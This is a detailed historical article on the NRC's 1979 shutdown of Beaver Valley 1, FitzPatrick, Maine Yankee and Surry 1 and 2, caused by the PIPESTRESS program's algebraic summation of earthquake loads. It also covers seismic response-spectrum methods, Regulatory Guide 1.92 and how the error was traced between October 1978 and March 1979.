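# The NRC's 1979 Shutdown of Five Reactors over an Error in Earthquake Stress Calculations

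## The five reactors, their safety piping and the earthquakes they were designed for

On 13 March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, ordered five power reactors into cold shutdown within 48 hours. A reactor in cold shutdown is off, depressurised and cooled to 200 degrees Fahrenheit or less. The five were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, James A. FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), which the NRC sent to every other licence holder ten days later, attributed the decision to a computer program called PIPESTRESS. The plants' designer, Stone and Webster of Boston, had used it to calculate the stress an earthquake would put on the safety systems' pipes. The program let some earthquake loads cancel each other out, so it could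 underestimate that stress. No earthquake had struck any of the plants, and no pipe had broken.

Two of the five reactors were already off line. Surry Unit 2 was down for steam generator repairs, and the NRC official who signed the orders told its owner to keep it down (Denton, 1979, Surry orders). Beaver Valley's owner had suspended power operation on 9 March (Denton, 1979, FitzPatrick order).

### Owners, designers and regulators

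The five reactors had little in common apart from Stone and Webster. Four utilities held the operating licences. Westinghouse had supplied the reactors at Beaver Valley and Surry, General Electric the one at FitzPatrick, and Combustion Engineering the one at Maine Yankee. FitzPatrick was a boiling water reactor, which makes steam for the turbine inside the reactor vessel. The others were pressurized water reactors, in which the water that passes through the core stays liquid under high pressure and gives up its heat in separate steam generators.

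This mixture was normal, because American utilities of the period bought a plant in two parts. According to a Congressional Research Service report on seismic design, written after the 2011 Fukushima accident, a utility hired an architect-engineer, then contracted with a reactor manufacturer for the core, the vessel and the equipment immediately around them, which made up about a tenth of the investment. The architect-engineer designed the rest. About a dozen such firms were in the business, each with its own preferred approach, and the report said that so much custom work made it hard to verify the safety of individual plants or to apply lessons from one plant to another. An error in one firm's method, however, was repeated at every plant where the firm used that method, regardless of the plant's owner or reactor manufacturer. It did not affect analyses done by other companies. At Maine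 Yankee, for example, Combustion Engineering ran its own earthquake analysis of the main coolant loop with a different program.

The utility that holds a plant's operating licence, called the licensee, answers to the government for the plant's safety, even when it has bought all the calculations from other companies. During the shutdown the licensees pressed the NRC to say what results it would accept. *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (Kenneke, 1979), a memorandum to the NRC's five commissioners, reported the staff's reply that the licensees had to prove that their analyses and fixes were valid. Duquesne Light Company dealt with the NRC over Beaver Valley, but several utilities owned the plant and Duquesne took only 47.5 percent of its output.

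The NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, directed by Harold Denton, reviewed designs and handled licences from headquarters in the Washington area. It had a project manager for each plant and engineers who could judge a stress calculation. The Office of Inspection and Enforcement had its own headquarters staff and five regional offices, whose inspectors visited the plants and followed up the reports that licensees must file when they find something wrong. An inspector with doubts about a calculation had to pass them on to Reactor Regulation. The chronology in the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* records a memorandum and several telephone calls before the engineers at Reactor Regulation formally took the lead.

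### What the safety piping does

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The chain reaction stops within moments, but the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. The Congressional Research Service puts the heat from this decay at about 6 percent of full power at first, falling gradually. Maine Yankee's licence allowed it to produce 2,630 megawatts of heat, according to the NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause*. Six percent of that is nearly 160 megawatts, which water has to carry away.

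Designers therefore worry most about losing that water. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, the coolant escapes, and the uncovered core can overheat until the fuel melts. To prevent this, an emergency core cooling system uses pumps, tanks and pipes to inject large amounts of water into the reactor, replacing what escapes. In a pressurized water reactor, the injected water contains boron, which slows fission. Designers must size the system for the worst break they can postulate, in which the largest pipe in the primary system breaks completely in two and water pours from both ends.

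Piping thus sits on both sides of the accident. Some of it holds the coolant in, and some of it delivers the replacement. For Maine Yankee, the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* sorted the piping that must survive an earthquake by three purposes:

- keeping the boundary around the reactor coolant intact
- shutting the reactor down and holding it there safely
- preventing accidents that could expose people off the site, or limiting their consequences

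Stone and Webster had analysed several systems with the faulty routine or with simpler methods checked against it. These included high-pressure and low-pressure safety injection, which are parts of emergency core cooling, and residual heat removal, which cools the core after shutdown. They also included the containment spray, which cools the building around the reactor, and some of the feedwater piping to the steam generators. Waste gas disposal and auxiliary steam were among them too, so not all of the systems would have mattered in an emergency.

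Designers duplicate safety systems in case one fails. If a pump fails to start once in a hundred attempts, two pumps with nothing in common will both fail about once in ten thousand. That calculation holds only if the failures are independent, but an earthquake shakes everything in the building at once. If a design mistake has left the supports of both pumps' pipes too weak, the second pump adds much less protection than calculated. Denton (1979) told a company president in Maine, who had sent President Carter a telegram about the shutdowns, that one earthquake could both cause an accident and stop the systems meant to deal with it. For example, the shaking could break a coolant pipe and also disable the emergency cooling that the break makes necessary.

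How far this applies in a real plant is debatable. In discussing Maine Yankee's design margins, the NRC (1979) staff pointed out that identical systems in different parts of a building may shake differently, so an earthquake that disables one may not disable the other. But a mistake in the program could weaken many supports at once, and in March nobody yet knew which ones.

### Designing a plant for an earthquake

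General Design Criterion 2, one of the NRC's basic rules for reactors, requires systems important to safety to withstand earthquakes, floods, tornadoes and other natural events and still function. It does not specify the strength of the earthquake, which depends on the site. The NRC's *Seismic and Geologic Siting Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a later printing of a regulation that the 1979 papers cite, gives the method for determining it. The applicant identifies the most severe earthquakes connected with the region's faults and geological provinces, assumes that each occurs at the point of its fault or province nearest the plant, and calculates the shaking at the site. The earthquake that could produce the strongest shaking there becomes the safe shutdown earthquake (SSE), which many of the 1979 papers also call the design basis earthquake. Everything needed for the three purposes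 above must keep working through it. As the NRC told Hart, the designers of the five plants had also chosen their earthquakes by working from a severe case, without estimating how often one might occur.

The SSE is the design earthquake that matters for public safety, but each plant also has a smaller one, the operating basis earthquake (OBE), which could reasonably be expected at the site during the plant's working life. Equipment needed for normal operation must survive the OBE undamaged. If the ground shakes harder than the OBE, the licensee must shut the plant down and show that nothing has lost its function before restarting it.

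Engineers state both as a peak ground acceleration, in units of *g*, the acceleration of a falling object. At 0.1g, a rigid object fixed to the ground is briefly pushed sideways with a force equal to a tenth of its weight. At all five plants, the designers set the vertical shaking at two-thirds of the horizontal.

| Reactor | Licensee | Type | Electrical output (MW) | SSE | OBE | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
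| Beaver Valley 1 | Duquesne Light Company, with other owners | Pressurized water | 852 | 0.125g | 0.06g | Soil |
| FitzPatrick | Power Authority of the State of New York | Boiling water | 821 | 0.15g | 0.08g | Rock |
| Maine Yankee | Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company | Pressurized water | 790 | 0.10g | 0.05g | Rock |
| Surry 1 | Virginia Electric and Power Company | Pressurized water | 788 | 0.15g | 0.07g | Soil |
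| Surry 2 | Virginia Electric and Power Company | Pressurized water | 788 | 0.15g | 0.07g | Soil |

The accelerations and foundations come from the NRC's answers to Hart. The outputs are those Kenneke subtracted to calculate each region's remaining spare generating capacity, with his joint figure for Surry split in half. The NRC's cost estimates used somewhat higher ratings for two plants, 830 megawatts for Maine Yankee and 822 for Surry 1.

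These are modest earthquakes. The NRC roughly matched the peak accelerations of the four SSEs to magnitudes between 5.0 and 5.3, but warned that converting old accounts of felt shaking into modern measurements was difficult and often controversial. The foundation matters because soil changes the shaking as it travels up from the bedrock, and the soil at Beaver Valley could amplify it. At a soil site, engineers also have to model how the ground and the building move together.

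The calculation for a pipe starts with the ground figure, but the pipe responds to the floor that carries it, and each floor moves differently as the building sways. Engineers describe the shaking at any point with a response spectrum. If a row of weights on springs, each tuned to a different frequency, stood on the same shaking floor, the spectrum would plot the most that each weight moved against its frequency. A length of pipe also has natural frequencies, so an engineer who knows them can read from the spectrum how strongly the pipe will respond.

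Hangers and other supports carry a pipe's weight and keep its response to an earthquake small by limiting its movement. Designers cannot clamp the pipe rigidly every few feet, because it needs room to expand as it heats up. They therefore use snubbers, which allow the slow movement of a warming pipe but lock when it moves suddenly.

In its account of Maine Yankee, the NRC described two methods Stone and Webster used to decide where pipe supports should go. For most pipes six inches or less in diameter, the firm used a simple static method. Engineers spaced the supports closely enough to raise the pipe's natural frequency to at least one and a half times the frequency at which the building would shake it hardest, then designed for a fixed sideways and vertical load. This method took little calculation but used more steel. Supports for larger pipes cost much more, so it was worth paying for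 a full dynamic analysis by computer, which usually showed that fewer supports would be enough. The program's results therefore helped determine how much restraint a large pipe received. If the program understated the earthquake load, the pipe could have too few supports, or supports that were too weak.

The engineer adds the calculated earthquake stress to the stresses from internal pressure, the pipe's own weight and other loads, and compares the total with the allowable stress, the highest the engineering code permits. Code writers set that limit well below the point at which the metal gives way, so a calculated stress above it does not by itself mean that the pipe is expected to break. For Maine Yankee, the NRC staff considered the effect of doubling the earthquake stresses from the 0.1g level in all 85 of the piping runs analysed there. In eleven runs the peak stress would then exceed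 the limit in the plant's own design documents, and in six it would exceed the less strict limit current in 1979. None would reach half of the metal's ultimate strength, and the staff thought it likely that even the six would stay below the stress at which the metal yields. These figures are for one plant, and for pipe rather than supports.

Before a plant gets its licence, the applicant writes a final safety analysis report, which fixes the design earthquakes, the methods of analysis and the stress limits. The regulator approves the plant on that basis, so a departure from the report is a broken commitment. In October 1978, Stone and Webster told the manager of Beaver Valley about an error in the stress analysis of some safety injection lines. According to a chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Congress, the matter was to go to the station's safety committee because it was, technically,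 a deviation from the report. The regulator applied the same standard after the shutdown. When Commissioner John Ahearne asked how far the NRC might relax its standards for the five plants, Kenneke answered that the licensing staff did not propose to reduce the margins on which the plants had been licensed. Licensees could use more refined methods to show that a pipe met its limit, as long as they added up the earthquake loads correctly.

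## How the computer program combined earthquake loads wrongly

An earthquake shakes a plant along three axes at once, two horizontal and one vertical. A pipe with bends responds to each of these motions in more than one direction, so when the floor moves sideways, a support may have to take a vertical load as well as a horizontal one. The engineer must combine the separately calculated loads that act on a support along the same line into a single figure to compare with the allowable stress. The PIPESTRESS subroutine SHOCK 2 combined them incorrectly by using algebraic summation, which adds loads with their plus and minus signs, so that a load of plus 80 and a load of minus 60 came to 20.

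### From a shaking floor to a load on a support

PIPESTRESS and NUPIPE, its successor at Stone and Webster, could both estimate earthquake loads by the response spectrum method, which calculates the peak shaking of a structure from the peak response of each of its modes of vibration. Other firms had similar programs, including ADLPIPE, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In April 1979 I. W. Dingwell, who wrote ADLPIPE, sent the NRC a memorandum with his working papers, and the NRC attached them to its answers to Hart. These documents set out the mathematics in full, and the main steps are common to all such programs.

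The engineer first models the pipe as a set of masses joined by springs. A heavy valve becomes one mass and a length of pipe another, and the springs represent the stiffness of the steel. Two tables of numbers, the mass matrix M and the stiffness matrix K, describe the system. The entries of K give the force on one mass when another moves.

After a knock, such a system vibrates in a limited number of patterns, each with its own frequency. These are its modes. In any one mode all the masses move in step and reach the ends of their swings together. The program finds the modes by solving

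K φ(n) = ω(n)² M φ(n)

where φ(n) lists how far each mass moves relative to the others in mode n, and ω(n) is the mode's frequency in radians per second. Multiplying φ(n) by minus one gives an equally good solution, because a pattern that swings left and then right is the same pattern as one that swings right and then left.

Any motion of the pipe is a sum of its modes, and each mode responds to shaking as a single weight on a spring would. For shaking along axis j, the program can therefore read the mode's peak displacement, D(n,j), from the response spectrum at the frequency of mode n. It multiplies this by a participation factor P(n,j), which measures how strongly shaking along that axis excites the mode. (North-south shaking hardly excites a mode in which the pipe swings east and west.) A last factor, L(n), converts the size of the swing into the load the engineer wants, such as the vertical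 force on a particular support. The signed peak in mode n from shaking direction j is then

r(n,j) = L(n) × P(n,j) × D(n,j)

D(n,j) is always positive, because a spectrum gives only the size of the largest swing. The sign of r(n,j) therefore comes from L(n) and P(n,j), which can be negative. A pipe with 20 modes and three directions of shaking has 60 values of r(n,j) for every load at every point, and the engineer needs to combine them into one.

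### Three rules for adding the directions

In the procedure that matters here, the program combines the three directions within each mode and then combines the modes. Designers had three rules for the directions. Each gives a combined load R(n) for mode n:

- algebraic sum: R(n) = | r(n,1) + r(n,2) + r(n,3) |
- absolute sum: R(n) = | r(n,1) | + | r(n,2) | + | r(n,3) |
- square root of the sum of the squares (SRSS): R(n) = √[ r(n,1)² + r(n,2)² + r(n,3)² ]

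The absolute sum is the most cautious because it assumes that all three peaks occur at once and push the same way. SRSS is the usual estimate for quantities that vary independently, and it is never less than the largest single load. The algebraic sum can be anywhere between zero and the absolute sum. When only one direction of shaking loads the support, all three rules give the same answer.

The standard rule for combining modes is also SRSS: R = √[ R(1)² + R(2)² + … ]. Modes with well-separated frequencies rarely peak at the same time, so adding their peak values directly would overstate the load.

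The following example is invented. It has one support, two modes and two directions of shaking, with the loads in arbitrary units.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Algebraic | SRSS | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | +80 | −60 | 20 | 100 | 140 |
| Mode 2 | +30 | +40 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Both modes, combined by SRSS | | | 72.8 | 111.8 | 156.5 |

In mode 1, algebraic summation gives a fifth of the SRSS load. In mode 2, where the signs agree, it gives 70 and SRSS gives 50, so algebraic summation does not always underestimate the load. For both modes together, algebraic summation gives 72.8 and SRSS gives 111.8. If the support could carry 100, it would pass under algebraic summation and fail under SRSS.

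The two rules differ by one term. For two loads a and b, (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. The algebraic sum includes 2ab, but SRSS leaves it out because it is as likely to be positive as negative when the motions are independent. In mode 1, 2ab is −9,600, which cancels most of the 10,000 that the two squares add up to.

### Why the signs carry no information

The sign of r(n,j) shows which way the load would act if the ground's motion along axis j drove the mode to its peak in the positive direction. But the ground moves back and forth, and a spectrum doesn't show whether the largest swing was positive or negative, or when it happened. The peak from north-south shaking may come two seconds before the peak from east-west shaking. The NRC's *Combining Modal Responses and Spatial Components in Seismic Response Analysis* (2012) justified SRSS on the grounds that the peak responses to the three directions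 are very unlikely to coincide.

In the invented example, the load found by algebraic summation depends on which direction the engineer labels positive. Suppose direction 2 is east-west, and the engineer counts west as positive instead of east. The building, the pipe and the spectrum are unchanged, but −60 becomes +60 and +40 becomes −40. The algebraic sum is now 140 for mode 1 and −10 for mode 2, and the combined load rises from 72.8 to 140.4. SRSS gives 111.8 both times. This is the root mean square of the two algebraic answers, so SRSS in effect averages over the two sign conventions, and the engineer has no basis for preferring either.

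Scavuzio (1979), a consultant to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, also concluded in *Report on the Meeting of July 11, 1979* that engineers cannot combine modal forces algebraically, because response spectra do not preserve their signs and phase relationships. He wrote that the signs are arbitrary because of the way a program scales its mode shapes. This scaling alone would not cause an error, since reversing the mode shape φ(n) reverses both L(n) and P(n,j) and leaves r(n,j) unchanged. The error arises because a response spectrum does not give the sign or timing of the peak. He also cautioned that the signs of forces within one mode do have a definite relationship to each other, so if a mode pushes one support up while it pulls the next one down, the two forces do act in opposite directions.

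### When adding with signs is correct

Loads that act at the same moment cancel or reinforce each other, so an engineer who knows the loads at each moment should add them algebraically, that is, with their signs. In a time-history analysis, a program uses a record of the ground's motion instead of a spectrum. It steps through the record in small fractions of a second, calculates the load from each direction at every instant, adds those loads together, and picks out the largest total. The NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for Beaver Valley ruled out algebraic addition "unless far more complex time-history analyses are performed". These analyses are expensive, and the NRC remarked decades later that usually only a major equipment system justifies one.

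Even a time-history analysis can go wrong in the same way. In April 1979 the regulator sent every licensee a bulletin, NRC's *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), asking them to check their calculations for faulty summation. The faulty methods it listed included time-history analyses that added the three directions algebraically when the three input motions were not statistically independent. If an engineer uses one recording for all three axes, the motions rise and fall together. This amounts to shaking the plant along a single diagonal line, so any cancellation peculiar to that line affects the result.

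Engineers sometimes use signed addition within the response spectrum method too, but to combine modes rather than directions. Some modes are so stiff that they simply move with the ground. They all peak when the ground's acceleration peaks, so the NRC, in its 2012 guidance, had designers add these "rigid" responses algebraically.

### ADLPIPE and the 33 percent claim

Dingwell had a physical reason for keeping the signs. He pictured an earthquake acting along one line, for example at right angles to a wall of a building that stands at an angle to the program's axes. To enter such an earthquake, the user splits it into components along the axes. These components belong to one motion and therefore rise and fall together, so adding their effects with signs is right. The formula he published for ADLPIPE in 1969 has this assumption built in. It gives the amplitude q of mode n as

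q(n) = Σ Ψ(n,l) × D(l,n)

where l runs over the coordinates of the masses, Ψ is what he called the modal participation matrix, and D(l,n) is the spectrum reading for coordinate l at the frequency of mode n. All the masses shaken along one axis share the same reading, so the terms collect into one for each direction:

q(n) = P(n,1) D(n,1) + P(n,2) D(n,2) + P(n,3) D(n,3)

Multiplying this by L(n) gives the algebraic sum r(n,1) + r(n,2) + r(n,3). The cancelling took place before the program calculated any loads. A user who entered all three directions in one run got one set of figures for each mode, which did not show how much had cancelled. Dingwell pointed out that users could avoid this by analysing each direction in a separate run and combining the results themselves.

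Treating an earthquake as a single motion along a skewed line works for a user who wants to study motion in a chosen direction, but not for a design earthquake, whose direction nobody can choose in advance and whose two horizontal motions and one vertical motion do not rise and fall together. Dingwell knew this. In a note to ADLPIPE's users that he dated to 1974, he wrote that realistically "the earthquake acts as three different earthquakes", and he described the program's existing method as "unconservative but realistic". He offered to insert other methods of adding the loads at a user's request, and expected to introduce them once the profession agreed on one.

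By 1979 he was defending the old results. He conceded in his memorandum that the algebraic sum within a mode could be as low as zero. But ADLPIPE combined the modes by SRSS, and he thought this step kept the final figure from differing greatly (he put it at 33 percent) from what an engineer would get by using SRSS for the directions as well.

This argument has some merit when many modes of similar size contribute to a load, because the signs agree in some modes and clash in others, and the positive and negative 2ab terms partly offset each other. In the invented example, mode 1 alone is 80 percent too low, but the excess in mode 2 brings the combined load to 35 percent below the SRSS result, close to Dingwell's limit. This offsetting depends on having several modes that matter, however. If the loads in mode 2 were a tenth as large, +3 and +4, the combined load would be 21.2 by algebraic summation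 and 100.1 by SRSS, a shortfall of 79 percent. No fixed percentage limit can hold, because the loads in a single dominant mode can cancel almost completely.

The numerical example that Dingwell attached to his memorandum to support his limit also shows that the limit can fail where one mode dominates. It uses a sample problem from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, with three modes and three directions of shaking. The total moment (bending and twisting together) at one point of the pipe was about 1.22 million with algebraic summation and 1.76 million with SRSS. The algebraic result is 31 percent below the SRSS result, just inside the limit. Dingwell's table gives the same comparison as a ratio, with the SRSS figure 1.44 times the algebraic one. But the total has three components, one about each axis, and a single mode supplies nearly all of the largest. For that component,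 the algebraic figure was 0.94 million and the SRSS figure 1.51 million, a shortfall of 38 percent, which is outside the limit.

This matters more to a designer than the average error, because each support has to carry its own load, and an overestimate at one support does not make up for an underestimate at the next.

### What SHOCK 2 did

Stone and Webster's program, SHOCK 2, had the error in the same place. On 8 March 1979 the NRC staff examined a sample run and learned that the program added the horizontal responses to the different components of the earthquake algebraically, and did the same with the vertical responses. In the notation used here, it took the algebraic sum of r(n,1), r(n,2) and r(n,3) for each line of action.

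How SHOCK 2 then combined the modes is less certain. Duquesne Light's report of December 1978, which the NRC summarised for Hart, traced the difference between PIPESTRESS and NUPIPE to the "intra-modal" force summation, the summation inside each mode. The shutdown orders likewise faulted only the treatment of the directions. The NRC's April bulletin listed algebraic addition across modes as a separate practice for utilities to look for, but did not attribute it to PIPESTRESS. SHOCK 2 most likely combined the modes by SRSS or another accepted rule, as ADLPIPE did, but this is an inference, because none of these documents states the rule. If SHOCK 2 had also added the modes with their signs, loads could have cancelled a second time, and the 1979 papers would probably have mentioned it.

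According to the NRC's Beaver Valley order, the error became significant in piping runs where horizontal and vertical shaking each produce both horizontal and vertical responses. A bent pipe with valves attached behaves this way. In a straight, simply supported run, most of the load along any one line comes from one direction of shaking, so there is little to cancel. The staff expected the greatest differences in pipe supports, restraints and the welds that attach them, but warned that a substantial number of places in the piping itself could also be highly stressed.

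NUPIPE did not let loads from different directions cancel, and in some instances its stresses were significantly higher than those from PIPESTRESS. According to Duquesne Light's report, the models used in the two sets of calculations also differed in mass distribution and support stiffness, though their geometry was similar. Comparing the final stresses therefore could not isolate the cause, and the staff needed to see how PIPESTRESS handled the loads in the intermediate steps. Stone and Webster told the staff that it had used the same revision of the program for Beaver Valley and Surry, and Denton reported in the Surry orders that a similar problem was to be expected there.

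The Reactor Safety Study, a large government assessment of accident risks, had already reviewed the seismic design of Surry, which it used as its model of a pressurized water reactor. Its reviewers wrote that the way the designers combined forces in the principal directions was "not correct". But they mistakenly believed that the designers had added absolute values, and so concluded that the results erred on the safe side. The NRC acknowledged the mistake in 1979. The reviewers could have found the error by checking whether the program dropped the minus signs before adding.

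### Regulatory Guide 1.92, before and after

The regulator had no specific guidance on how to combine earthquake forces when the five plants went through their original safety reviews. The NRC told Hart that some design organisations used algebraic summation, others SRSS and others absolute sums. Stone and Webster was not alone in using algebraic summation. According to Dingwell, ADLPIPE was the only publicly available program of its kind from 1968 to 1973, and its licensees over the years included Westinghouse, United Engineers and Constructors, and the French reactor builder Framatome.

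In the shutdown orders, the NRC called the practice an "incorrect treatment" that nobody had recognised at the time. In its answers to Hart, it said the practice had been accepted in part of the industry and was the state of the art when the plants were designed, but was clearly unacceptable by 1979. Both accounts can be true, since a mistake can be common, but only the answers to Hart make clear that a competent firm could have made this one by doing what other firms did.

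In December 1974 the regulator issued Regulatory Guide 1.92, which set out acceptable methods for combining both modes and directions. The NRC said in 1979 that designers using spectra should combine the responses to the different directions by adding their absolute values or by a technique such as SRSS, and that either method conformed to the guide. According to Duquesne Light, the guide applied only to plants whose applications were docketed after April 1975, which excluded the five reactors. Unlike a regulation, a regulatory guide describes methods that the staff will accept, and an applicant may use a different one if it can justify the result.

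Revision 1, issued in February 1976, kept SRSS for modes with well-separated frequencies but set more cautious rules for modes whose frequencies lay within 10 percent of each other. Two modes at 5.0 and 5.2 cycles per second, for example, stay nearly in step through several swings, so their peaks may well coincide, and SRSS would understate the total. According to *A Response Spectrum-Based Modal Combination Rule for Peak Seismic Response*, the revision's grouping method and ten percent method both treat the responses of close modes as fully correlated, so they add in full. In February 1977, Dingwell released a version of ADLPIPE that offered the guide's rules as an option alongside the old method.

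Scavuzio listed four methods in use by the summer of 1979: the absolute sum, SRSS, SRSS with close modes added absolutely, and a rule that adds the largest modal effect to the SRSS of all the others. He wrote that the NRC accepted only the absolute sum and the version of SRSS that allows for close modes. In the invented example, where the two SRSS mode loads are 100 and 50, the fourth method gives 150, while SRSS gives 111.8.

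Later revisions refined the arithmetic but did not bring back algebraic summation of directions. Revision 3, which the NRC issued in 2012 as an editorial update of a 2006 text, still accepts SRSS for combining directions. It adds an alternative called the 100-40-40 rule, which takes the full load from one direction and 40 percent of the load from each of the other two, in the least favourable combination. In the invented example, the modes combine by SRSS to 85.4 for direction 1 and 72.1 for direction 2. The rule then gives 85.4 + 0.4 × 72.1 = 114.3, while SRSS gives 111.8. Comparisons cited in the guide found that the 100-40-40 result ranged from 1 percent lower to 16 percent higher than the SRSS result.

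For the modes, the 2012 text replaces the choice between "independent" and "fully correlated" with a sliding scale. It multiplies each pair of modal responses by a correlation coefficient between 0 and 1, adds up all the products and takes the square root:

R = √[ Σ Σ ε(i,k) R(i) R(k) ]

where i and k each run over all the modes. If the coefficient ε is zero for every pair of different modes, the formula reduces to SRSS. Its value depends on how close the frequencies are and on the damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away, because heavily damped modes stay correlated over a wider gap in frequency. For damping of 2 percent or less, modes within 10 percent of each other still count as close. At 5 percent damping the window widens to 25 percent. Designers may also go on using the 1976 rules for modes, provided they account separately for the very stiff modes that the analysis leaves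 out.

NRC staff reviewed the guide again in May 2018, in a paper with the same title, *Combining Modal Responses and Spatial Components in Seismic Response Analysis*. They found that the 1976 window of 10 percent, which ignores damping, did not fit well with the newer definition of close modes. They also wanted a more rigorous test of the spectrum rules, because the earlier benchmark had compared them with only one time history. They called for more research on hard rock sites, where the spectrum often shows no clear frequency above which modes follow the ground. The work would take about three years and begin in fiscal 2019 or 2020 if funding allowed. Staff did not consider the update critical because they expected no applications for new reactors in the next several years.

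## How the discrepancy was found, October 1978 to March 1979

The error in SHOCK 2 came to light by accident when Stone and Webster had to recalculate a few pipes at Beaver Valley for another reason and used NUPIPE. The NRC (1979) reconstructed the sequence in a chronology that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent in June 1979 to Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House subcommittee on energy and power. The compilers warned that the chronology might not be accurate for events before the meeting of 8 March, and its first four entries rest on the memory of a Duquesne Light representative.

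### A pump modification and fourteen heavy valves

Beaver Valley's safety injection system was due for a modification to increase its pumps' net positive suction head, the margin against water boiling at a pump's inlet because of low pressure. Such boiling reduces the pump's flow and can damage it. To get data for the modification, Stone and Webster entered the system's six-inch lines into NUPIPE. Duquesne Light did not report any results from this stage to the NRC.

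The station then learned from a supplier that some of the system's check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, were heavier than the designers had assumed. According to the NRC's notice to other licence holders, the manufacturer, Velan, had put the wrong weight on its drawings. Stone and Webster had to correct the assumed weight of fourteen valves. A heavier valve pulls harder on the nearby supports when the floor shakes.

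Stone and Webster put the correct valve weight into the NUPIPE model and concluded that neither the piping nor its hangers needed to change. But the analysis also showed too much stress at several anchors, the points that hold a pipe fixed. The firm blamed errors in its original hand calculations, which had used charts to check pipes between two and a half and six inches in diameter. The wrong valve weights had little effect themselves, but correcting them led the engineers to recheck pipes that had already passed, this time with a different program.

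### Three reports in six weeks

On 2 October 1978 Stone and Webster told Beaver Valley's station manager about the hand-calculation error. The station superintendent asked for specifics. Stone and Webster and the utility, Duquesne Light, met at the site on 13 October and exchanged more information on 23 October, and each time Duquesne Light asked for further detail. On 25 October Stone and Webster staff visiting the site told the utility that one safety injection line would be significantly overstressed in an earthquake. Duquesne Light then telephoned the NRC's Region I office at King of Prussia, Pennsylvania.

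The NRC logged the call as a licensee event report on 26 October. According to the report, hand-calculation errors had put stresses above the piping code's limit in one of the system's six flow paths. The next day, the NRC's regional office told headquarters that five points on small piping could exceed the limit if the safety injection system ran during the design earthquake. Duquesne Light planned to change the supports before the unit restarted in mid-November.

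A Region I inspector visited the plant from 31 October to 3 November. He asked how anyone could be sure that the error affected only the points reported, only the safety injection system, and only Beaver Valley. The NRC did not find out until March that nobody could be sure.

Meanwhile, on 9 November, Duquesne Light's station superintendent wrote to the NRC's regional office to withdraw the original report as erroneous. The lines "were thought to have been hand calculated only," Werling (1978) explained in *LER 78-53/01T*, but they had later been analyzed by computer and found acceptable. He did not name the program, but it was almost certainly PIPESTRESS, because Duquesne Light's next report described a 1974 PIPESTRESS analysis of some of the same lines. If so, the utility had relied on results from the faulty program to withdraw a warning based on the sounder one.

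Region I forwarded the correction to headquarters on 16 November, reporting that no piping was inadequately supported. The inspectors had returned to the plant that week and found no further information. One of them then telephoned the site every working day from 30 November to 5 December to ask for more.

The full report arrived on 6 December. Duquesne Light concluded that it had reviewed, approved and satisfactorily completed the corrective action, which consisted of adding one snubber and redesigning one support on a single pipe. The NRC, however, understood that two of the three lines in question had failed, and that strengthening one had reduced the stress on the other enough that it needed no changes. The utility attributed the overstress to differences between PIPESTRESS and the chart method.

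According to an attachment, a wider search by Stone and Webster had identified 103 lines in the annulus, the space around the edge of the containment building, that the firm had originally designed by hand calculation. It reviewed 55 of them and found them acceptable. For the other 48, Duquesne Light seems to have relied on PIPESTRESS results from 1974, which were also "acceptable".

The clue was in the same attachment, where Duquesne Light stated that NUPIPE summed forces within each mode more conservatively than PIPESTRESS did, but did not describe either method. It defended PIPESTRESS's older method as an accepted technique for plants of Beaver Valley's generation. It also wrote that PIPESTRESS was the basis for "all computerized Category I pipe stress analysis performed", Category I being the equipment that must survive the SSE. A reader who doubted the method could have inferred that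 the doubt applied to much more than one pipe.

### From the regional office to headquarters

On 11 December the inspector telephoned the site again. He also called the project manager for Beaver Valley at the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation to ask for an engineer with whom he could discuss technical questions, and he had a preliminary talk with one on 14 December. From 18 to 20 December he was back at the plant, where he read Stone and Webster's detailed report and went through it with representatives of both companies. On 22 December he put his remaining questions to the Reactor Regulation engineers by telephone, and they agreed that there was a possible problem.

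The letter accompanying the NRC's *Inspection 50-334/78-34* (1979) names the inspector on the December visit as D. Beckman. The chronology refers only to "the inspector", so it is less certain that Beckman also asked the questions in early November. On 16 March, Denton told a congressional hearing that an inspector's diligence deserved much of the credit for bringing the error to his attention. The NRC repeated the compliment in its answers to Senator Hart, but neither Denton nor the NRC named the inspector.

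On 18 January 1979 Region I put the inspector's concerns in a memorandum. Region I wanted the two programs' results reconciled, to make sure that the design methods were "neither incorrect nor unconservative", and wanted the licensee to review any other piping that a faulty calculation might have affected. It mailed the memorandum to the headquarters of the Office of Inspection and Enforcement and asked headquarters to forward the information to Reactor Regulation.

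The inspector gave the project manager a copy himself on 23 January. Around 2 February they found that nobody had formally transferred responsibility for the problem. The project manager filled in a form that day asking Reactor Regulation's Engineering Branch for help. On 5 February headquarters told the inspector that the engineers were working on the problem and that a formal transfer would follow.

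*Conference Call to Stone and Webster and Duquesne Light Company* (Wigginton, 1979), which the chronology omits, suggests when the transfer happened. D. Wigginton, the project manager in March, made the call as his next step and wrote it up a few days later. He reported that Inspection and Enforcement had identified the pipe stress issue in a 23 February memorandum from an official named Jordan to one named Vollmer. If that memorandum was the formal transfer, Region I's request had taken 36 days to pass from one office to the other.

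On 1 March Wigginton and a colleague, Steve Hosford, telephoned both companies and asked for a PIPESTRESS printout. Wigginton wrote that they were willing to go through the code themselves to find out why it differed from NUPIPE. Stone and Webster's representatives said they could not send it without corporate approval, because the firm's policy was not to release codes or calculation methods to anyone. The NRC could look at the codes in Boston but not take them away. Wigginton and Hosford asked whether the firm could bring them to the NRC's offices in Bethesda, Maryland, and the representatives said it might be possible. After consulting colleagues, the two decided to hold a meeting within a week. Wigginton arranged it with Duquesne Light for 8 March and kept the next day free in case they needed it.

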